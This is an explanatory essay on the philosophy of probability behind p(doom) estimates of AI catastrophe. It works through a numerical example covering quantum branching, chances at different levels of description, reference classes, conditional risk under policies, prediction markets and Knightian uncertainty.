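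"Measure" here means the weight of branches, not their number. A branch's weight is the square of a quantity called its amplitude, and a branch with a weight of 0.9 matters nine times as much as one with a weight of 0.1. *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared* discusses a paper in which Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll argue that it is a mistake to treat all branches as equally probable, and that these weights are the only rational guide to credence. Critics of many-worlds reply that if every result is certain to occur, it is unclear what the weights are probabilities of. But p(doom) should be about the same whether it is based on branch weights or collapses, so this dispute matters less here than a question about society.

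That question is how far quantum events affect what companies and governments do. Lewis thought they affect even a coin toss, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and the air. Over decades the effect on society is probably large. Tiny disturbances can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so branches that separated fifty years ago may have different presidents and AI researchers. Over a few years the effect could be much smaller, because the people would be the same and a few storms and illnesses might not change a policy that a large majority already supports.

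Some of what matters for D doesn't vary between branches. *Quantum Immortality*, an essay about surviving AI doom, uses a thought experiment with seven coins, which land differently in different branches because of quantum uncertainty, and an unknown digit of π, which is the same in every branch. Whether a particular method of training AI reliably produces safe systems may be more like the digit.

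Suppose, in the worked example, that the danger is high in every future branch. If the effects of quantum events spread widely enough to make both the vote and its consequences as uncertain as the table suggests, the branches in which D occurs have a total weight of 29%. If the policy passes in nearly all branches, that weight is close to 20%. If present conditions also determine how well the policy will work, it is close to 0 or 100%. A person could have a credence of 16.4% in D in each of these cases.

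Quantum events probably affect whether a catastrophe happens by 2100, so the share of branches that end in catastrophe is probably between 0 and 1, though it could be very close to either. The comparison with cancer also makes the idea look stronger than it is, because doctors estimate a patient's risk from thousands of similar patients, and nobody has observed another branch.

### Chances at a coarser level of description

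Quantum events seem irrelevant to many of the chances people rely on. A casino, for example, can set its odds without knowing which theory of quantum mechanics is right. Briggs observes in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance* that chances compatible with determinism seem to be everywhere in casinos, statistical mechanics (the physics of heat and gases) and evolutionary theory.

List and Pivato explain how such chances might exist. They show that a system can be deterministic in its finest details and still have more than one possible future at a coarser level of description. For example, a coin has a vast number of possible exact trajectories, but people usually describe the result as just heads or tails, and each of those descriptions covers many arrangements of particles.

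Their example starts with a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 1/2, the next number is twice as large. If it is above 1/2, the next number is 2 minus twice its value. Starting from 1/7, the sequence continues 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7 and so on, and no step is random. If each number up to 1/2 is labeled A and each number above it B, the sequence begins A, A, B, B, A, B.

Someone who sees only the letters can't predict the next one. If the first letter is A, the number lies between 0 and 1/2. Numbers up to 1/4 lead to another A and the rest lead to B, so the possibilities divide equally, as they do after every further letter. The sequence of letters therefore behaves exactly like the tosses of a fair coin.

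List and Pivato offer a test for telling such chances from ignorance. A probability reflects only ignorance if it would become 0 or 1 for someone who knew the entire history at the chosen level of description. Someone halfway through a recording of an old football match may give her team a probability of 2/3, but that figure only reflects her ignorance, because the history of football already contains the result. It does not yet contain the result of tomorrow's match. Similarly, police who give a probability of 1/3 that Jones committed a murder are ignorant of the past, but their forecast that thieves are more likely to strike at the railway station than on a quiet street would remain a matter of probability even if they knew all of the city's social history.

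By this test, D could have a real chance at the level of companies, laws and elections. Someone who knew everything that people and institutions had done up to October 2026 would still be unsure how the century would end. Choices belong at this level too. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that human choice is as real as the weather or the economy, even if physics is deterministic. But in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a simple probabilistic model to argue that, on assumptions List accepts, determinism in physics would imply determinism at the level of people, who then could not act otherwise.

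Even if List is right about choice, the size of the chance depends on the level. List and Pivato accept this and say they have defined chance relative to a level, not chance in itself. Suppose, in the worked example, that the danger is in fact high, the policy will pass and no catastrophe will follow.

| What the description includes | Chance of D |
|---|---|
| Companies, laws and public events, but not the level of danger | 16.4% |
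| The same, plus the level of danger | 29% |
| The same, plus whatever already settles the vote | 20% |
| Every particle, if physics is deterministic | 0% |

All four rows describe the same world on the same day. The figures don't move steadily towards the outcome as the description gets finer, since the second is further from it than the first. An engineer who has discovered that the danger is high would be foolish to keep 0.164 as her credence in D just because that is the chance at a level that leaves out her discovery. List and Pivato would say that she has changed level, which is a fair description but doesn't help anyone decide which row to call the true p(doom).

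A coarse description may not even determine the chances at its own level. List and Pivato note that their sequences of letters are compatible with many other sets of chances. They favour 1/2 because of the symmetry between A and B, and society has no such symmetry. They also require that laws at the relevant level determine the chances. Luke Glynn, who also defends chance in a deterministic world, relies on the probabilistic laws of sciences other than fundamental physics. One such law, in genetics, is that each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene with equal probability. Nobody knows of a law that gives the rate at which societies like ours lose control of their machines, and there may not be one.

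### The fate of other civilisations

Another approach needs no special laws. If many civilisations in the universe build advanced AI, someone could call the fraction that suffer a catastrophe the true p(doom). That fraction would be a fact regardless of what anyone believed, and even if every civilisation's fate had been fixed since the Big Bang.

The uniqueness of our future doesn't by itself rule out a real chance of catastrophe. Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, points out that every event is unique in some respects and belongs to a kind in others. Nobody can repeat a particular coin toss at the same time and place, but people treat tosses as repeatable because they have learned that the date and the choice of coin hardly matter.

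Nobody has learned which features matter for civilisations. Of a thousand imaginary civilisations that fit the worked example exactly, 164 (16.4%) suffer a catastrophe. The danger is high in 500 of the thousand, and 145 of those (29%) suffer one. Of those 500, 350 adopt the policy, and 70 of them (20%) suffer one. A civilisation in the last group belongs to all three classes, and each class gives a different fraction. If "similar" means similar in every detail, its class contains only itself, and the fraction is 0 or 1 again.

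Kyburg's rule for such cases is, roughly, to use the narrowest class for which there are statistics. There are none for AI catastrophes, and he accepts that someone with no information about a class knows only that the proportion lies between 0 and 1. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (Kim 2024) makes this lack of statistics look permanent. It proves that, under some basic assumptions, a machine can learn a true objective probability only if it can calculate it as a frequency in the true population. The theorem is about machines, but human forecasters also lack a population of civilisations in which to count catastrophes.

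People can sometimes work out the chance of a one-off event from its parts. With a map of Lewis's labyrinth and a fair coin, someone could calculate the 42% before anyone walked it. But D depends on inventions and political decisions, which have no track record comparable to that of coin tosses.

Lewis would add that a chance is different from a frequency. If a thousand civilisations each had a 16.4% chance of catastrophe, 150 or 180 of them could easily have one by luck alone. If ours is the only civilisation that ever builds advanced AI, the frequency will be 0 or 1 even if the chance was in between.

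### Treating the true risk as an unknown quantity

Some people who believe the risk is real prefer to give a range of possible values, each with its own probability. Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for an AI forecasting contest. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, although the people he surveyed gave much higher figures on average.

Bates started from Carlsmith's chain of conditional claims and asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, how likely each claim was if someone invents artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in every area). The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI growing powerful enough to disempower humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build and use it. Multiplying the six averages gave a risk of 18.7%.

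He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied them, and Bates treated the result as the risk in one possible world. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates took the geometric mean of the risks, 1.6%, as his best estimate. This kind of average is based on multiplying the values instead of adding them.

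The results bunch at the low end because the steps are multiplied together, so one low answer sharply reduces the product and a high answer can't make up for it. In Bates's example, six steps at 60% each give about 5%. If four steps are at 60% and the fifth is at 10%, the product is already down to about 1.3%, and a final step at 100% leaves it there. Most simulated worlds contain at least one low answer. The few without one have very high risks, which pull the ordinary average far above the typical value.

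The worked example would show the same pattern if high danger had a probability of only 0.2. The average chance of D would then be 0.2 × 29% + 0.8 × 3.8%, or about 8.8%, but there would be an 80% probability that the real chance was 3.8%, less than half the average.

For a single bet, the figure to act on is the ordinary average, not the lower geometric mean. Suppose again that high and low danger are equally probable, and that someone safe on another planet sells tickets that pay $100 if D happens on Earth. A ticket will cost her $29 on average if the danger is high and $3.80 if it is low. She doesn't know which it is, so her fair price is the ordinary average of the two, $16.40. The geometric mean of 29% and 3.8% is about 10.5%, and if she sold tickets for $10.50, she would expect to lose $5.90 on each. Likewise, the credence in heads for Lewis's coin with three possible chances is the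 ordinary average of those chances, 62%.

Bates partly concedes this when he says that people could argue about whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds. His simulations hardly change the ordinary average. Because he draws the six answers independently, the average product must be close to the product of the average answers, which is the 18.7% he began with, though he loosely puts the average at "perhaps around 15%". His claim that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think therefore doesn't follow. He found that a risk of about 18.7% can consist of many small risks and a few very large ones.

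That is still worth knowing for decisions that can wait for more evidence. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, because giving up much of the economic benefit of AI for safety might be worth it in a high-risk world but would not be in a low-risk one.

His simulations probably don't show a range of real chances, though. They show how much 42 people disagree, and disagreement between a pessimist and an optimist doesn't mean there are two possible states of the world. Bates also warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the probabilities vary independently, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, with an average of 25%. If the probabilities are always equal, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, with an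 average of 41%. So correlation can change the average as well as the spread.

The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world also depends on the level of description. In the worked example, at the level where the danger is a settled fact, there is a 50% probability that the chance of D is only 3.8%. At the level of particles, if physics is deterministic, there is an 83.6% probability that the chance is zero and a 16.4% probability that it is 1. At the level that leaves the danger out, the chance is certainly 16.4%. Someone could make the world sound very safe or only moderately safe by choosing a level, without learning anything about AI. The average chance is 16.4% at every level, so the onlooker's credence doesn't depend on which of these chances, if any, is the real one.

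## The view that only the risk under a stated policy is well defined

The onlooker's 16.4% is of little use to a legislator voting on the safety policy. It includes a 40% probability that the policy will pass, and her vote will help decide whether it does. She needs to know the risk with the policy in force and the risk without it. Some people conclude that a p(doom) is incomplete until the speaker names a policy, just as nobody can say how long it takes to reach Paris without knowing whether the traveller will walk or fly.

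### Objections to the bare number

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, reproduces in full Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about the term p(doom). Yudkowsky had spent two decades telling people to stop trading guesses about when advanced AI would arrive, then saw them trade p(doom)s instead. His first objection was that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given what people do.

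He had four other objections. People who give the same number may have very different ideas of how things work. Forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it. Most people lack the calibration training that would make their number meaningful. And people use p(doom) as a sort of astrological sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts. These four would also apply to a probability conditional on a stated policy, so only his first objection is about what the number means.

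Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Two people who both say 30% might answer this very differently. If one proposes a mandatory test and the other a worldwide ban, they disagree about the danger even though they gave the same probability.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller complains that people treat p(doom) as a fact of nature, like the Planck constant, when it could rise or fall dramatically depending on how humanity responds to AI. Some people who give a number agree that it can change. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a talk in which the researcher Katja Grace put the overall probability at 19% and added that people could change the inputs to her calculation. For example, more work on what goes on inside AI systems would change the probability that we can't make them do what we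 want.

A bare p(doom) can even suggest the opposite of what the speaker believes. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 40% if companies race ahead and 1% if they slow down, and is 98% sure they will slow down. Her p(doom) is about 2%. A listener who hears only the 2% could easily conclude that companies don't need to slow down.

Raemon recommends giving at least two figures, one for the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and one for the risk all things considered. The first depends mostly on how hard it is to build superintelligence safely, and the second also depends on how competently humanity will go about it. An engineer may know a lot about how hard the problem is but no more than anyone else about how competently humanity will handle it.

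### Acts, states and outcomes

The demand for a policy comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory with three basic parts. *States* are possible conditions of the world that the person choosing can't affect. *Acts* are her options. Each act produces a definite *outcome* in each state.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain and someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Rain is a state, taking the umbrella is an act and getting wet is an outcome. The probability of rain is 30% whatever she does. The probability that she gets wet is 30% if she leaves the umbrella at home and close to zero if she takes it. In Savage's theory, she works out the value of an act a by averaging over the states s:

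value of a = the sum over all s of P(s) × u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is how good the outcome of a would be in state s. The probability P(s) doesn't depend on a, and the formula never uses a probability that she will choose a.

In the worked example, the level of danger is part of the state and catastrophe is an outcome. But high danger doesn't settle whether catastrophe happens, so Savage's theory needs more detailed states. If the policy never causes a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without it, then under high danger there is a 20% probability that catastrophe would happen with or without the policy, and a 30% probability that it would happen only without the policy. Under low danger, both probabilities are 2%. Averaging over the two levels of danger gives the probabilities of three states: catastrophe with or without the policy, catastrophe only without it, and no catastrophe either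 way.

| State | Probability | Result with the policy | Result without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe would happen either way | 11% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Only the policy would prevent catastrophe | 16% | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe would happen in neither case | 73% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The risk is 11% with the policy and 27% without it. The legislator can weigh this 16-percentage-point difference against the cost of the policy without forecasting the vote.

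Treating catastrophe itself as a state leads to a bad argument for doing nothing, which is that money spent on safety is wasted if AI is going to destroy humanity and unnecessary if it isn't. The same reasoning would show that nobody should wear a seat belt. The argument fails because the spending may change whether AI destroys humanity.

### Learning that a policy passed and putting it in place

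Naming a policy isn't enough to define the risk. "The risk if the policy is adopted" can mean the probability of catastrophe on learning that society adopted the policy, or the probability if someone put the policy in place regardless of what would otherwise have happened. In the worked example, the first is 17.75% and the second is 11%.

Whether the policy passed is evidence about the danger. Learning that it passed raises the probability of high danger from 50% to 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5%, and learning that it failed lowers that probability to 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

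The computer scientist Judea Pearl invented a notation for the other meaning. He draws a causal model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Here, one arrow runs from the danger to the policy, because warning signs influence the vote, and both the danger and the policy have arrows to catastrophe. The expression do(policy) means deleting every arrow into the policy, setting the policy to "adopted" and leaving everything else unchanged. Since the policy no longer depends on the danger, its adoption is not evidence about the danger, and the probability of high danger stays at 50%.

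The two formulas differ only in how they weight the levels of danger:

P(D | policy) = the sum over levels of danger of P(D | policy, danger) × P(danger | policy)

P(D | do(policy)) = the sum over levels of danger of P(D | policy, danger) × P(danger)

| What someone wants to know | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on learning that society adopted the policy | 0.875 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.02 | 17.75% |
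| Risk on learning that society did not adopt it | 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.04 | 15.5% |
| Risk if someone puts the policy in place | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 | 11% |
| Risk if someone keeps the policy from being in place | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.04 | 27% |

An onlooker should therefore be slightly more worried on learning that the policy passed than on learning that it failed, even though the policy cuts the risk by more than half. Statisticians call this kind of reversal, which is common in medicine, Simpson's paradox. For example, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because doctors send the sickest people there, but more of them would die if the intensive care unit closed.

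Society's habit of reacting to warning signs also makes the policy more useful. If a lottery imposed the policy with the same overall probability of 40%, regardless of the danger, the risk would be 0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 27%, or 20.6%. The actual risk is 16.4%, because society tends to adopt the policy when the danger is high, which is when the policy reduces the risk most.

Some decision theorists don't think a choice requires Pearl's operator. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that evaluates acts by ordinary conditional probabilities. If the legislator applied it carelessly, she would vote against the policy because 15.5% is lower than 17.75%. The theory's defenders can reply that she has already seen the warning signs that influence her vote, so the vote gives her no further evidence about the danger. If the signs have convinced her that the danger is high, she should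 compare 20% with 50%, and under both theories she should vote for the policy.

### Reading conditional forecasts

People who estimate the risk under a particular policy rarely make clear which of the two meanings they intend. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group includes Daniel Kokotajlo, whose earlier p(doom) was 70 to 80%. Its scenario, Plan A, describes a deal between the United States and China, and the group's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

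The group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the plan happens, and thinks that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. Suppose the risk without the plan is 60%. The overall risk is then between 51% and about 58%, depending on how likely the plan is. Someone who heard only the overall figure couldn't tell that a plan might cut the risk to 15%.

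That comparison assumes that the 15% is the risk that would remain if someone put Plan A in place. It might instead be the risk in the sort of world that would adopt Plan A, which is probably unusual. Its leaders may have seen something terrifying, in which case 15% is too high an estimate of the risk under the plan in a more typical world. Or they may be unusually competent and would have handled AI fairly well anyway, in which case it is too low.

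A policy that does nothing can look effective if competent governments are more likely to adopt it. Suppose that half of all possible governments are competent, and that the risk is 10% under a competent government and 40% under an incompetent one, with or without the policy. Competent governments adopt the policy 80% of the time and incompetent ones 20% of the time. The probability of catastrophe is then 16% given that a government adopted the policy and 34% given that it didn't. A reader who mistook this difference for the policy's effect would think that the policy cuts the risk by more than half.

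The same problem affects conditional prediction markets. In these markets, people trade tickets that pay if an event happens, and the organisers cancel all the trades if a stated condition isn't met. Since nobody could collect on extinction, suppose that D in the worked example is a major AI accident that people survive. Two tickets each pay $100 if the accident happens, but trades in the first are valid only if the policy passes, and trades in the second only if it fails. Well-informed traders would price them at about $17.75 and $15.50 respectively. A government that picked the option with the lower price would reject a policy that reduces the risk from 27% to 11%.

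The traders are right to price the tickets for the sort of world in which the policy passes or fails, because they can lose money only if their trades are valid. The government's mistake is to treat those prices as measures of the policy's effects.

One remedy is to publish everything the legislators know before trading ends. The prices would be $20 and $50 if everyone knew that the danger was high, and $2 and $4 if everyone knew it was low. Either pair favours the policy. Another remedy is to make the decision by lottery occasionally and cancel all trades the rest of the time. Because a lottery's result doesn't depend on the danger, the prices would be about $11 and $27. But a government is unlikely to leave an important AI law to chance, and traders would have little reason to study a question if they expected the organisers to cancel nearly all their trades.

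Without a lottery, forecasters can try to correct for whatever affects both the policy and the risk, as the do formula corrects for danger, but they have to identify every such factor. Danger is the only one in the worked example, but in reality competence, fear, wealth and relations between governments may all matter too, and some of them push the conditional figures in opposite directions.

### Whose policy, and how safe is safe enough

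In the discussion of Yudkowsky's question, LessWrong user 1a3orn asked, "Whose policy?" The policy could be a treaty, a rule from American regulators, or a change of heart among the top 20 people at each of the top 20 AI laboratories. These would have different effects, and no single actor can choose among all of them. Other critics doubted that a necessary and sufficient policy exists. If any one of 13 measures would work, each is sufficient but none is necessary. It would make more sense to ask for a minimal sufficient policy, one that would no longer be enough if weakened.

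1a3orn also pointed out that a policy can be a rule for responding to circumstances. In the worked example, suppose the warning signs always reveal the danger, and society adopts the safety test if and only if the danger is high. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 12%. That is only one percentage point higher than if society always used the test, and society avoids the burden of the test half the time.

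Society's present behaviour is also a rule of this kind, although a less reliable one, and the risk under it is 16.4%. So the overall probability could count as the risk under a stated policy, in which people keep reacting to danger as they do now. Someone who says that only such risks are well defined can hardly object to the 16.4% figure if whoever gives it also states that policy.

Comparing several policies can avoid an argument over a single one. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four possible futures and what each would need to turn out well. They prefer "Off Switch and Halt", a strategy that, according to the essay, depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways.

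Participants also disagreed about what it means to "prevent" extinction. Every realistic policy leaves some risk, and one critic asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that reduced it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. The safety test in the worked example, which leaves a risk of 11%, would be sufficient only by the first standard. One participant suggested that the standard should be a risk no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another proposed that a policy is sufficient if, once it is in force, preventing an AI catastrophe no longer needs to be civilisation's top priority.

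A defender of the question compared this objection to a quibble about mending a door. If someone says the door needs a new hinge, nobody insists that the hinge only has a certain probability of fixing it, because the point is to find out what the person thinks is broken. This is a fair defence of the question as a way to start a conversation, but a government choosing between a cheap policy and an expensive one has to know the probability of catastrophe under each.

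### The choices a policy leaves open

Even a stated policy leaves open what people will do next. Once the safety test is law, regulators might not enforce it, companies might not comply, and a later government might repeal it. The table's 20% for high danger with the policy in force has to cover all these possibilities.

Suppose that, when the danger is high, regulators enforce the test strictly with probability 2/3, and that the risk is 10% if they do and 40% if they don't. The risk under the policy is then 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 40%, or 20%. Someone who thinks that 16.4% is incomplete because it averages over the vote could equally say that 20% is incomplete because it averages over enforcement. If she adds strict enforcement to the policy, the new figure still averages over other things, such as who will pay for the inspectors. She could keep adding to the policy until it listed every relevant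 thing that anyone will ever do, but nobody could adopt a policy like that.

The choices a policy leaves open can determine whether it helps at all. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an essay responding to the AI Futures Project's scenario, considers the worry that the deal might break down. Countries would have accumulated more computing power in the meantime, so a renewed race to superintelligence could be faster and more dangerous than if they had never made the deal. The essay answers that it isn't clear how much of the risk comes from speed. The plan also calls for the parties to destroy the computing capacity they built under the deal if it fails, but they would still have to choose to do so.

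If the risk is 10% with no deal, 5% with a deal that lasts and 40% with a deal that collapses, then the risk with a deal is 5% + 35% × p, where p is the probability of collapse. This is below 10% only if p is less than 1/7, or about 14%. Two experts who agree on every technical question could still disagree about whether the deal makes humanity safer, because they have different views on how likely future presidents are to keep it.

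Savage's theory offers a sensible place to stop adding detail. A person treats her own options as acts and counts other people's choices as part of the state of the world if she can't influence those choices. The legislator can average over what regulators will do, just as she averages over what engineers will discover. If her vote would affect enforcement, for example by funding more inspectors, she has to include that effect when comparing her options.

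The chief regulator divides givens from choices differently. She may take the law as given, but strict enforcement is something she can choose, so if she knows that the danger is high, she compares a 10% risk with a 40% risk. Both women are right, and neither list of policies is the only correct one. This supports a weaker claim than the one at the start: a p(doom) is an incomplete guide for someone who can affect the outcome until it is broken down by her options.

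### When the overall number is useful

Buck Shlegeris, who gave a 35% probability of AI takeover within ten years, said in the discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint that it would be "crazy" to talk about the risk of takeover without ever giving an overall figure. But he finds it more valuable to discuss the probability of a bad outcome given some assumption about how misaligned AI systems are and some strategy for reducing the risk. He uses these conditional estimates to decide which possible futures to try to improve.

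Aryeh Englander, who was writing a doctoral dissertation on estimating p(doom) when Marcus quoted him, offers another defence. He agrees that the number matters only for particular decisions, but points out that people with a higher "default" p(doom) will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. A rough figure may be enough for them. If someone would make the same decision at any value between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate is in that range, she gains nothing from a more precise estimate.

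Englander's argument works better for the risk without a policy than for the overall risk. A policy can't remove more risk than would exist without it, so if the risk without the policy is tiny, an expensive policy isn't worth having. In the worked example, the most a policy could remove is 27 percentage points. Using the overall risk of 16.4% would make that limit too low, because the overall risk is calculated on the assumption that society will often adopt the policy. A high risk doesn't justify a policy by itself either. If the risk were 90% with or without a safety test, there would be no reason to pay for the test.

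The overall number is most useful to people who have to live with the outcome and can do little to change it. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira discusses how his figure informs his choices. The problem is simpler for a woman who is deciding how much to save for a retirement 30 years away and has no influence over AI policy, because the risks under policies that nobody will adopt are irrelevant to her. If she knows only what is in the worked example, she should use 16.4%.

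## The view that no single number is justified

The 16.4% is only as accurate as the table it comes from, and nobody has such a table for the real world. Some critics conclude that nobody should state a single p(doom). They argue that there are no similar events to estimate it from, that people understand the situation too poorly to give odds, that the outcome depends on ideas nobody has had yet, or that the evidence so far fits optimistic and pessimistic theories equally well.

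### Which events count as similar

The risk estimates people trust most come from counting how often an event happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), an essay against p(doom), begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the same records.

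There are no such records for AI catastrophes. The essay points out that someone could class extinction by AI as a new technology going wrong, as the loss of a species or as an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and that each description suggests a different probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

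*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives useful guidance, not just those that define probability as a frequency. If a subjectivist accepts any coherent credence, she doesn't need a reference class, but it is unclear why anyone should act on her number. If she wants a credence that her evidence supports, she has to decide which past cases are relevant and how much weight to give them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that calling a probability a credence doesn't help until we know which objective considerations should constrain it.

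Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if we treat all probabilities as conditional. In the worked example, the probability of D is 16.4% given only the table and 29% given that the danger is high, and we don't need to ask which is the unconditional probability of D. But we still have to choose which one to act on, and Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't settle that.

This problem does not rule out numbers altogether, because car insurers face it too. Their estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents they use, which is good enough for their purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between insurance and harder cases is "a matter of degree, not kind". Political events are harder to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015, which no country had done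 before. A forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

The choice matters to the extent that it changes the answer, and for AI it changes the answer greatly. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about extinction risks. The median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary questions. Even among the experts, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more. This disagreement is a good reason to give a wide range, though even a wide range excludes some numbers.

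Track records are little help in choosing between these forecasters, because small probabilities are hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she hugely exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Those figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, which is still far more than anyone will ever answer.

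Cosmos Institute draws the stronger conclusion that p(doom) is unfalsifiable and so gives no information about the world. If someone says 30%, neither survival nor catastrophe would prove her wrong. But the same is true of any single probability between 0 and 1, including a 36% chance that a particular child in Graunt's London would die young. A person can still criticise such a number before the outcome by asking whether it fits the evidence.

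*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to discuss AI. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. There had been too few launches to measure the risk by counting failures. But the managers' figure was still hard to believe, because it meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one, and engineers had already warned about the shuttle's seals.

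### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they understand a situation too poorly to give it a number. Cosmos Institute treats AI catastrophe as a case of uncertainty, and thinks that a p(doom) makes it look like risk. Subjectivists reply that anyone can state a degree of belief about anything, so uncertainty differs from risk only in how confident the speaker is. The institute answers that this works only where later events can correct the number.

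Knight's distinction is real, and a single number hides it. Suppose one bag holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A sensible credence in drawing red is 0.5 for either bag. If someone then draws a red ball from each bag and puts it back, her credence should stay at 0.5 for the known bag but rise to about 0.67 for the other, assuming she began by thinking every mixture equally likely. Similarly, two people could both give a p(doom) of 16.4%, one based on years of good evidence and the other on a guess, and the second should be much quicker to change her mind. This is a reason to say how firm a p(doom) is as well as how high it is.

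The argument against giving a single number is a weaker argument against estimating the risk at all. A legislator who declines to estimate the danger of AI still has to vote on the safety policy. Price argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable in such cases, because doing nothing is also an option.

Cosmos Institute replies that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap and reversible measures, and wait for agreed milestones before spending more. This is sensible advice, but following it still requires judgements of probability. Governments know that pandemics happen, and they would be foolish to spend as much preparing for an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention as a threat that governments rightly don't worry about much. Anyone who compares the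 two threats this way has judged a pandemic much more probable, even without writing down a percentage.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related difficulty. A careful forecaster has to allow for the possibility that her model is wrong, but she can't use the model to estimate how likely that is or what the risk would be if it were. She can still put bounds on her overall estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the table in the worked example is badly wrong, and has no idea what the risk is in that case. Her overall estimate is then 0.9 × 16.4% plus between 0 and 10 percentage points, so it lies between about 14.8% and 24.8%.

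### Ideas nobody has had yet

Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on what people discover, and anyone who knew a future discovery today would already have made it. The physicist David Deutsch extends this argument to probabilities. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes him as saying that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" of something that new knowledge will affect. Deutsch uses "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet.

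In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch criticises Martin Rees, among others. Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Deutsch regards this as prophecy, because survival depends on knowledge that people haven't created yet. He therefore thinks Rees was wrong to give any number, whether 50% or another.

This argument applies to future interventions. A legislator can compare the risk with and without a mandatory safety test, but she can't estimate the risk under a policy nobody has thought of yet, and such a policy may be what eventually makes AI safe. In a passage printed in New York Moves, Deutsch imagines a prisoner who might escape by having a new idea. The prisoner can't know the idea today, so he shouldn't plan as if it will never exist. Deutsch adds that "difficult" doesn't mean "improbable". When mathematicians call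 a problem hard, they don't mean that nobody is likely to solve it.

Even if all of that is true, it doesn't rule out a probability for the outcome, because people can often forecast a result without knowing the ideas that will produce it. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, or she could play equally well herself. Some of the ideas that beat her may be new even to the grandmaster. But she can be 99% sure she will lose. A patent office can't foresee next year's inventions, but it can estimate how many applications it will get.

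Deutsch's own argument about the prisoner seems to depend on this kind of forecast. He says that even if every possible way out is unlikely to work, only one has to. If there were ten independent ways out, each with a 10% chance of working, the prisoner would have a 65% chance of escaping. If many unlikely opportunities add up to a good chance, that chance must have a size. And because D either happens or doesn't, new ideas can't add a third outcome, though they could lead to either one in ways nobody imagines.

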